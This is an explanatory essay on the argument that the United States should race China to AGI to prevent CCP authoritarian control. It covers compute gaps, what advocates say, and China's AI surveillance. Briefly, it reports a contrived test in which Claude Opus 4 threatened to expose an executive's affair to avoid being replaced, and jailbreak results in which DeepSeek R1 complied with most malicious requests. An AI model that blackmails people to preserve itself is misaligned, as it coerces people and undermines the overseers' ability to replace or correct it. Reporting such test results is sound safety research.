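# The authoritarian-control argument for racing China to AGI

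## What is the argument, and how does it differ from the claim that China is careless?

Supporters of the authoritarian-control argument for racing want the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, before China does. They think the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would use AGI to watch and control its own population, make its rule permanent and coerce other countries, even if the system were safe and did exactly what the party wanted. Many also make a separate argument, that Chinese developers or officials would take too little care and could set off a catastrophe that nobody could stop.

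The authoritarian-control argument is about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with AGI that worked, so it doesn't depend on China being careless. Suppose Beijing were as careful about AI catastrophe as the most careful American laboratory, running the same tests and delaying a dangerous system for just as long. Fear of a Chinese accident would no longer be a reason to prefer an American win, because an American program would be at least as likely to have one. Fear of how the party would use AGI would remain, and if anything would be slightly stronger, since a careful developer is more likely to build a system that works.

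In this debate, an AI system is "aligned" if it does what its controllers intend, whether or not their intentions are good. A system that reliably identifies dissidents for a secret police is well aligned in this sense. "Loss of control" means that an AI system pursues its own ends and no government, Chinese or American, can stop it. People who fear this outcome often have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI.

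The control premise is that a safe AGI controlled by the CCP would be much worse for the world than one controlled by the United States or its allies. The carelessness premise is that China's government or laboratories would take less care than American ones to avoid an AI catastrophe. A person can hold either premise without the other, and different evidence bears on each. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company, cites both facial recognition in Xinjiang and the fact that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The facial recognition is some evidence of how the party uses technology that works, but it is very little evidence of whether a Chinese laboratory would notice that it was losing control of its newest model.

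### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. AGI will give great power to whoever controls it.
3. The CCP would use that power badly, and much worse than the United States or its allies would.
4. China could get to AGI first.
5. Racing makes that less likely, at an acceptable price.

The argument needs the comparison in step 3, which is easy to leave out. If an American government would use AGI just as badly, the world would gain nothing from the United States winning the race instead of China.

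Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing in a more general form in order to argue against it. They define an actor as racing when its main aim in AI policy is to speed up its own development and so reach AGI before anyone else. A racing government therefore avoids slowing its own developers, whether by regulation or by voluntary restraint, and tries to slow its rivals. So a ban on selling advanced chips to China counts as racing if its purpose is to slow China down, even though it does not speed up any American laboratory.

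They find four assumptions behind the view:

- Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
- Controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every other power.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to start.

Most of this matches the five steps above, but the assumption about decisive strategic advantage is stronger than the control argument needs. The reasoning is that AGI could automate most labor, that large groups of AGI systems could then speed up economic and technological progress enormously, and that a country so far ahead in both would be far ahead militarily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have doubts about this assumption, but they don't count anyone who rejects it as a racer, because they think a race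 has a finish and the losers can catch up if no one gains a decisive advantage. Anthropic, by contrast, warns in its paper that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It describes an ongoing contest in which it still wants the United States to stay well ahead.

The control argument applies whether or not China's ruling party seeks to dominate other countries. If the party used AGI only to make itself irremovable inside China, it would already have done much of what its critics fear. The larger fear is value lock-in, in which one regime or set of values governs the future and can no longer be displaced. A decisive strategic advantage is one way this could happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the most common worry among supporters of racing in nearly these terms: an authoritarian state wins lasting world domination, abolishes free elections and entrenches totalitarian control of the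 population.

The reconstruction and the control argument also differ in whose interests they count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deal mainly with the claim that racing serves the racer's own national interest. They separate this from the moral claim that a country ought to race. For anyone who gives equal weight to people everywhere, the moral claim requires that the country's victory be much better for the world. An American who cares only about American security has a reason to fear any rival with a decisive advantage, even a fairly benign one. That reason would hold even if Beijing were careful, and it doesn't depend on the control premise. The control premise is about what is good for the world, so it has to be convincing to Brazilians and Indonesians as well as Americans.

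Some reasons for building AGI quickly have nothing to do with China or with which country gets there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two on behalf of those who favor racing. If people put AGI to good use, it could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so it is better to have it earlier. Alignment research may also depend on having more capable systems to study and work with, in which case going slowly would improve safety less than it seems to.

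### Where China's attitude to risk comes in

None of the first four steps is about how careful China is. China's attitude to risk matters only in the last step, where it affects the downsides of racing. The main downside is a greater chance of losing control of AGI.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose an American program in a hurry would end in loss of control one time in ten, while a careless Chinese program, left to finish first, would do so three times in ten. Then an American win cuts the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Someone who saw no difference between the two governments would still want the United States to race. Now make the Chinese program as careful as the best American laboratory, with no rival close behind it, and put its risk at one in twenty. An American win now *adds* five percentage points of risk, and some other benefit has to pay for them. For people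 who think about the whole world's interest, the control premise is the obvious candidate. (The sums also flatter racing a little, because they assume that the country that races wins.)

A more careful China might also be slower, which would weaken the claim that it could reach AGI first. In discussing their fourth assumption, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that the United States has no urgent need to race if China is not planning to build AGI rapidly. In the thought experiment, China therefore has to become more careful without slowing down.

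The difference between the premises also shows up in the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate the racers' view. Two powers each choose whether to race or hold back. The payoffs are these, with the first power's listed first:

| | Second power holds back | Second power races |
|---|---|---|
| **First power holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First power races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of the numbers in the table matters. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each power does better by racing, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A power gets the 4 by racing alone, winning, and keeping control of what it built. If the lone racer were careless and lost control of its AGI, both sides would end up near 0. The game would then stop being a prisoner's dilemma, because a power that expected its rival to hold back would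 do better to hold back too. The table therefore fits a fear of Chinese control quite well but a fear of Chinese carelessness badly. A racer who fears carelessness has an interest in persuading Beijing that the danger is real.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first and longest objection is that racing means giving up some safety for speed, which raises several catastrophic risks at once. One is takeover by a misaligned AGI. Another is misuse of an aligned AGI by whoever controls it, the same danger that the control premise attributes to China in particular. They also include a preventive war by a state that expects to lose the race.

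### How close China is in late 2026

American companies' AI models lead China's by about half a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, found a similar gap in its own tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The gap is narrower in hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for comparable models released in the first nine months of 2025. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) declared in a joint report with the House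 select committee on the CCP that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity.

The size of the gap depends on the measure. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Arena, a website where users vote blind between two models' answers, gave the best Chinese model 1488 points in the week of November 16 and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By the standard formula for such ratings, users would prefer the Google model about 56% of the time. But when the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October around harder and mostly private tests, the gap between the leader and the best Chinese model with open weights (a model that anyone can download and run, or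 soon will be able to) grew from three points to 12, with scores of 58 and 46. The tests changed, so this does not mean that the Americans suddenly pulled away, but hard tasks are probably a better guide than users' votes to who will build AGI first. None of these rankings include models that either side has built but not released.

The American lead in computing capacity is far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers for Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips would fill them. Their estimate was the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center,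 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centers, projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

China also appears to be behind in the supply of chips for these buildings. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Much of the problem is high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that China cannot yet make at scale. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

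China is half a year behind in models despite having much less computing power. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls, attributes this to their talent, loopholes in the controls, and the large-scale copying of American models' outputs. If that is right, China stays close partly by copying American models, and overtaking them would be harder than keeping up. China could still do so, particularly if the United States slowed down or Chinese laboratories got many more chips.

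Neither country is clearly ahead in adoption. China has more than 700 million AI users, according to CNN's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), while the United States has about ten times as many AI data centers. After requesting documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, the House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Six months earlier, in May, Anthropic had written that businesses used these models less than the leading closed ones. But it also warned that Beijing could make up for somewhat weaker models by building them into its economy and security apparatus faster than democracies do. China would not have to reach AGI first to do that.

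## Do advocates of racing argue from Chinese authoritarianism or from Chinese carelessness?

The best-known essays favoring an American lead argue mainly from Chinese authoritarianism, while American officials argue mainly from national advantage. Chinese carelessness comes up in several of the main texts, but usually to support another argument.

Advocates' reasons fall into four kinds. Suppose again that Beijing is as careful about AI catastrophe as the most careful American laboratory, and see what becomes of each:

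- The CCP would use AGI to repress its own people, stay in power for good or dominate other countries. This reason survives.
- The United States would lose power, safety or wealth if a rival got ahead. This survives as well, because a careful rival is still a rival.
- Chinese developers would cause a disaster, either by losing control of a system or by making it easy to misuse. This reason disappears.
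- A large lead would give American developers time to make their own systems safe. This survives in part.

The argument about time is about American carelessness. With China close behind, American companies would feel pressure to skip tests and release early. But a close rival creates that pressure only for someone who minds losing to it. A government that did not care which country came first could let its developers slow down whenever they liked, whatever the lead. The argument therefore also needs a reason why losing would be bad. If Beijing is careful, that reason can't be fear of a Chinese accident, so it has to be national advantage or fear of CCP control. A careful China would probably also take longer itself and be easier to talk into a joint slowdown, so the United States might need less of a lead.

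### The long essays put dictatorship first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, partly separates the two arguments in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a widely read series of essays. Its chapter on China has one section on "the authoritarian peril" and another on why a healthy lead matters for safety. In the first, he warns that obedient machines could replace the soldiers and police whose disloyalty threatened past regimes, allowing the CCP to rule permanently. He writes that he does not know what the right values are. He says he fears a permanent dictatorship because he wants a world that can still experiment and correct its mistakes, not just because he thinks American values are better.

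Aschenbrenner also admits that he does not know what the party intends. He points to its record, including mass surveillance, the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong, but allows that even with superintelligence it might behave responsibly abroad. So he is asking readers not to take that risk, and his case does not depend on a Chinese plan for world conquest. Earlier, though, he argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will dominate everyone who lacks it, which would give Americans a reason to fear any rival, even a democratic one.

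For safety, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be about two years ahead. It could then pause for perhaps six months during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, to get more assurance that it could trust and control them. With a two-month lead, it would have no margin. He mentions Chinese carelessness only once, in a parenthesis, where he says China could get through the intelligence explosion sooner if it stole an American model and then applied less caution than the Americans. Carelessness matters there because it would make China faster. Aschenbrenner does not say that a Chinese accident would be worse or more likely than an American one.

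His view doesn't change even if Beijing takes the danger seriously. He calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, because any government that believed in AGI enough to fear it would also see that economic and military supremacy was at stake. He would instead wait until the United States is certain to win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. That guarantee would leave the CCP in power at home, perhaps with very capable AI. The offer makes sense as a way to stop the CCP from dominating other countries, but it would be odd if the main fear were permanent one-party rule inside China.

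*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separate chapters on the danger from AI systems themselves and the danger from people who would use them to seize power. He ranks the CCP first among those who might seize power, ahead of democracies with strong AI industries, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies, including by implication his own. He gives three reasons: China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state. None of these reasons concerns how well Chinese laboratories test their models. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

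Amodei expects Beijing to be prudent in one area, the prevention of biological attacks. He is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but thinks countries might agree on restraint there, since even dictatorships do not want large-scale bioterrorism.

The argument about time comes at the end of the essay. Amodei would deny China chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, giving democracies a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully. He rejects a general halt because he expects authoritarian countries to keep going. He argues that the technology is too valuable and that nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. Chinese caution would make some difference here, because a government as worried as Amodei about losing control of AI might want to stop too, although each side would still have to check that the other had done so.

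In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. On Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, the same pause would use up nearly the whole lead, which helps to explain why he wants chip controls as well as faster American progress. He also worried that, if the two countries were level, what China built might not be safe, and he said he would be happy for the Chinese company DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. That fits a fear of accidents, because someone who feared only what the party would do with obedient AI would have less reason to help Chinese companies make their AI obey.

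Later in 2026, Amodei reversed the order in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He began the part on geopolitics with national power, arguing that AI would become the dominant source of military and economic strength and that a country three years behind would be hopelessly outmatched. He then added that AI might make repression permanent, which made it "all the more important" that the strongest countries be democracies. The policies are much the same as in January, with tight chip controls and a coalition of democracies, but someone who read only this essay would think he was arguing mostly from national strength. He is also not a full advocate of racing, because although he wants to hold China back, he also wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful American models and a government that can block their release.

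### Where carelessness gets more weight

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 uses all four kinds of reason. It starts with authoritarian control, arguing that past regimes needed people to carry out surveillance and repression and that powerful AI may remove that need. On the military balance, it reports that China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build something like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

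The evidence of carelessness appears under the claim that neck-and-neck competition discourages responsible development in both countries, rather than under its own heading. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories publish safety results, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) dangers as of 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused dangerous requests about CBRN weapons far less often than leading American models did.

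This is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies do less to stop strangers from misusing their models. The gap of 94% to 8% is large, though it comes from one model and one kind of jailbreak, and the Kimi result suggests that the problem extends beyond DeepSeek. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. But none of this measures how likely a Chinese laboratory is to lose control of a much more powerful system. What a laboratory publishes is also an imperfect guide, since it can run tests without publishing the results. Anthropic acknowledges that growing numbers of Chinese researchers and policy experts worry about AI safety, but says that their concern has not yet produced practices equal to American ones.

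Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it thinks will go best if the United States is well ahead. Supporting them would make little sense if it thought the Chinese were incapable of caution. But Anthropic refuses to see the contest as a race with a finish line, which complicates the argument that a lead gives the United States time for safety work. If the contest never ends, a country that uses six months of its lead for safety will have to regain those months or continue with a smaller lead.

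Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, raised both authoritarianism and carelessness a year earlier, when he spoke to the House select committee on the CCP. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) says that AI from authoritarian countries would inevitably be "imbued with authoritarianism", whatever the people building it wanted. This worry differs slightly from Aschenbrenner's because it concerns the character of the models as well as who commands them. Clark had some evidence from a test in which Anthropic had DeepSeek's R1 play an online content moderator. R1 favored the party's known restrictions, and it also gave harsher ratings to posts that criticized human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. That suggests that Chinese censorship affects how models behave outside China, but it falls far short of proving that AGI would spread one-party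 rule.

On misuse, Clark reported that R1-0528 refused four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. Two of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The American models were stricter, but they still answered about half of the questions.

Clark's evidence about accidents came from the United States. In a contrived test, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to expose him. Clark said that models from every major laboratory did similar things, and concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He may have meant that Chinese laboratories would not manage the danger. This is the carelessness premise, and the blackmail test does not support it. Or he may have meant that Americans have no authority over Chinese laboratories. That is plainly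 true, but it would matter much less if Beijing could be trusted to supervise them.

### Companies and officials talk more about dominance

It is hard to tell from a slogan whether the speaker fears authoritarian control or wants ordinary national advantage. One test is whether the speaker would mind if Japan or Britain built AGI first. Somebody who fears dictatorship should not mind nearly as much as somebody who wants American dominance.

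Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote in a 2026 post that the real danger to AI safety lay in letting "any nation other than the United States" set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). That phrase covers America's allies as well as China, so his argument can't be about dictatorship. If it is about carelessness, he is accusing every other country of it. President Trump made similar statements in September. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading "China, and all others".

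Earlier official documents have the same emphasis. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. Trump's executive order of January 2025 aimed to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan, which the administration published that July, opens by saying that the country is in a race to achieve that dominance. The plan's cover carries the slogan "Winning the Race", which Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) calls "bold, if uninspired".

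Some officials talk about authoritarianism. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that authoritarian regimes had used AI for surveillance and propaganda, and told European allies not to work with them. Senator Ted Cruz has said that if China wins, AI will become a tool for global surveillance and control. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both men also using the contest to argue against regulation. Cruz wanted to beat China by "outracing" it in innovation instead of imposing European-style rules on American companies. Vance's main complaint about authoritarian AI was that it threatened other countries' national security.

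Republican Representative Gary Palmer told a House hearing in 2025 that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", without mentioning China's form of government. Abiri also quotes this line.

None of these officials says much about Chinese accidents. That isn't surprising in an administration that favors light regulation, because an official who dwelt on the danger of losing control of AI would invite questions about American laboratories. But Abiri and Transformer gathered many of these quotations to show how politicians and companies cite China to resist regulation, so they were less likely to include speeches about human rights.

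Chip policy is better evidence of what the administration believes. Anyone who expects AGI soon and fears what the CCP would do with it has a strong reason not to sell China the chips. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But in 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, which angered many national security experts, according to Phenomenal World. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to make its own. To him, winning meant the world running on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

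These officials reject the first step of the control argument, the claim that AGI is near, but they still want to win the race. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes two goals that help explain this. A government can pursue AI as a decisive weapon, in which case it should guard its systems closely, or it can pursue economic supremacy, as in a race to secure oil. Sacks was mostly talking about economic supremacy, which a government can pursue partly by selling to the other side.

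Technology executives use both vocabularies. In its submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI wanted American-led AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", and Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fox Business in December 2024 that the United States had to lead because its adversaries would use the technology. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese "global dominance" the single greatest risk of AI. In August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

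The table sorts these reasons by how much weight each advocate gives them. A dash means the reason is missing from the argument or statements in question.

| | Authoritarian control | National advantage | Chinese carelessness | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Main reason | Strong | Only as a source of speed | Strong |
| Amodei's interview with Schneider, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Brief | Main reason |
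| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | Yes | Main reason | — | — |
| Clark, June 2025 | Main reason | Yes | Strong | — |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Main reason | Yes | — | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Main reason | Strong | Yes | Strong |
| Amodei on policy, 2026 | Second | Main reason | — | — |
| US officials, 2024–2026 | Sometimes | Main reason | Hardly ever | — |
| *Does it survive if Beijing is careful?* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* | *In part* |

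Convincing evidence of Chinese caution would remove roughly half of Clark's case, but it would require little change to Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays and would hardly affect the officials' arguments.

Beliefs about whether superintelligence can be controlled may explain this pattern. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements and identifies a group who think that the first country to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. A central belief of this group is that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to keep control of it. People who believe this have much more reason to worry about Chinese success than about a Chinese accident. The opposing group expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so a slightly more careful winner would not reassure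 them much. The carelessness premise is most useful to people in between, who think that good safety work could prevent a catastrophe and that China would not do it. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between the two views.

### Who tells the race story, and who gains from it

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and finds that talk of an AI cold war comes largely from officials and policy experts who see AI, with its civilian and military uses, as crucial to national security and to ideological competition. The narrative therefore rests on both national advantage and the clash of political systems, much as the speeches do. Critics cited in the review reply that it exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests.

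Several advocates of racing have commercial interests in it. Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer, and would profit from the enormous building program he recommended. OpenAI invoked China in support of faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign against a California safety bill, and the campaign warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and its chief executive later took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

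Anthropic would also gain, because tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models' outputs would hold back companies that compete with it. Clark also asked Congress to speed up federal purchasing of AI, and in the same testimony he advertised Anthropic's models for the intelligence agencies. However, the mandatory testing that Amodei wants would bind his own company.

Some of the interests conflict. Nvidia, which makes its money selling chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Since companies use the same goal to justify opposite policies, the goal alone doesn't show which policy is right. But a claim may be correct even if the speaker profits from it, and the CCP's record in Xinjiang does not depend on who cites it. The critics also have backers to declare. Transformer's main funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, also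 funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls.

A more damaging reply is that China may not be racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race to AGI comes almost entirely from the West, and from people who stand to benefit from it. A fair amount of evidence supports him. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI. The government has not tried to pool the country's computing power for a single large project. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

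However, "almost entirely" may go too far. In 2017 Beijing announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. Abiri finds comparable, though not identical, rhetoric in Beijing. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 a computer scientist writing in the party's newspaper described AI as the commanding height of great-power competition. *Das trügerische Narrativ des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (2025), a German summary of a study of Chinese, American and European AI policy, calls the arms-race story deceptive in its title but reports that all three powers see AI as part of a global competition. China is most likely competing hard in AI without having committed to a sprint for AGI.

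If China is moving slowly toward AGI, that would mostly weaken the claim that it could get there first. It would not make the party's rule less authoritarian. Nor would it show that Beijing is careful, since a government can be slow because it lacks chips or doubts that AGI is near. Xi did warn officials in April 2025 that AI would bring "unprecedented risks and challenges", but he was also urging them to master advanced chips.

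American talk of a race could also affect how careful China is. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's first line, about global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

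## Could AI make one-party rule in China much harder to end?

AI could make one-party rule in China much harder to end, mainly because the party would need fewer people to obey it. There is fairly good evidence that AI already helps Chinese police keep order. But people still make the arrests, and the party may not need the world's best AI to stay in power.

### Why rulers need people

No dictator can watch, arrest or shoot a whole population alone. Informers have to report their neighbors, clerks keep the files, police make the arrests and, in the worst case, soldiers fire on a crowd. Any of them can refuse, warn the target, leak the files or change sides. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The party court-martialed him and found other commanders who obeyed. One refusal is rarely enough.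 Regimes fall when many people refuse at once, and each person is more likely to refuse if they expect others to.

Like Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, Amodei thinks AI could free autocrats from their dependence on enforcers. In his January essay, he expects powerful AI to be able to break into almost any computer system and make sense of everything it finds. It could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and the police could break up a group before it had properly formed.

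The party would be watching its enforcers too. A colonel who wants to organize a coup has to sound out other officers, and an AI system that scans every message has a good chance of detecting the first conversation. So AI could make mutiny harder long before it can replace soldiers.

AI could also personalize propaganda. Amodei imagines an AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses what it learns to shape all their opinions. He thinks much stronger models could win most people over to almost any ideology. This is the most speculative part of his case. He points to users who have become delusional or fallen in love with chatbots. Those cases show that AI can strongly influence some people, but not that a government could use it to choose what most people believe.

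Unless the party has obedient machines that can use force, it will still need some human enforcers, who can refuse orders as General Xu did. Amodei describes swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen around. He mainly fears that a handful of people could operate such a force without anyone else's cooperation.

Even then, the party would depend on the engineers who maintained the drones and whoever held the passwords. These people would be few, but each would have far more power than an ordinary officer, and a security chief who controlled the system could turn it on the party's leaders. AI would therefore protect the party better against crowds than against its own top officials, and one-party rule might give way to one-man rule. AI also wouldn't stop a leader who wanted to liberalize, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union.

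### What China already does with AI

The harshest example is Xinjiang, the northwestern region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Anthropic notes that security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data platform flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to camps for what they called education and training. Although software produced the list, people still had to round up and guard the detainees.

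These methods have spread to the rest of the country, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. In 2022, people in several cities protested against China's Covid lockdowns. The police tracked down even some protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it made joining them anonymously much harder.

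Local governments are now trying to connect their many sources of data. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, runs a control center called the "City Brain". Western media reported in 2021 that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. It tracks garbage violations and the number of visitors to parks, but in 2019 it also shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. One town in the district hired Baidu to build a system that would detect crowds and set off an alarm. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou recognized a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

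Language models are a more recent addition. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 to its City Brain in 2025, and many police bureaus announced similar plans. Fujian's prison service uses DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments. Shanghai's prosecutors have software that can recommend sentences, and defense lawyers can't see or challenge the model behind it.

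Some of these claims are probably exaggerated. Ryan and colleagues did not check them in detail, and they warn that officials and vendors both gain from overstatement. They judge that the city systems are still at a fairly early stage in using generative AI. Censorship is further along, since software now scans huge amounts of material and deletes banned posts within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still wanted people for political and cultural judgment.

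DeepSeek and most other commercial models also aren't good enough at Uyghur or Tibetan to monitor what people write in those languages. Companies have little reason to improve them, so the state is paying for that work.

China's leaders want to make more use of AI for online control. In November 2025 the Politburo, the party's second-highest decision-making body, held a study session on governing the internet. The European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that the Politburo used the session to embrace AI as a tool for controlling the internet, after some earlier hesitation.

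### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Beraja, Kao and two other economists. It matches news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, by place and date, with about 28,000 contracts that public security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. When local unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

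It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used differences in the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether a protest also breaks out in a given prefecture, an administrative area the size of a large city and its surroundings. The researchers tested whether weather that favored protests led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

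One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by more than half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference, which suggests that well-run local governments did not cause the reduction.

The study also has some direct evidence about enforcers. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI had replaced some police work, but the departments still needed people to act on its results.

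These results are good evidence that AI helps the police, but weaker evidence that it keeps the party in power. The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. Its simplest version misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, though the version that controls for population meets it. The police's earlier purchases were also not random, unlike the weather. The study excludes the few nationwide events, so it can't show whether AI would stop protests like those of 1989. Its authors do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI yet. But the data end before police had modern language models, so the results may understate what AI can do now.

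Repression also seems to help the industry. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for ordinary commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Who buys surveillance AI abroad?

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists later counted 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest seller with 250, while the United States had 215.

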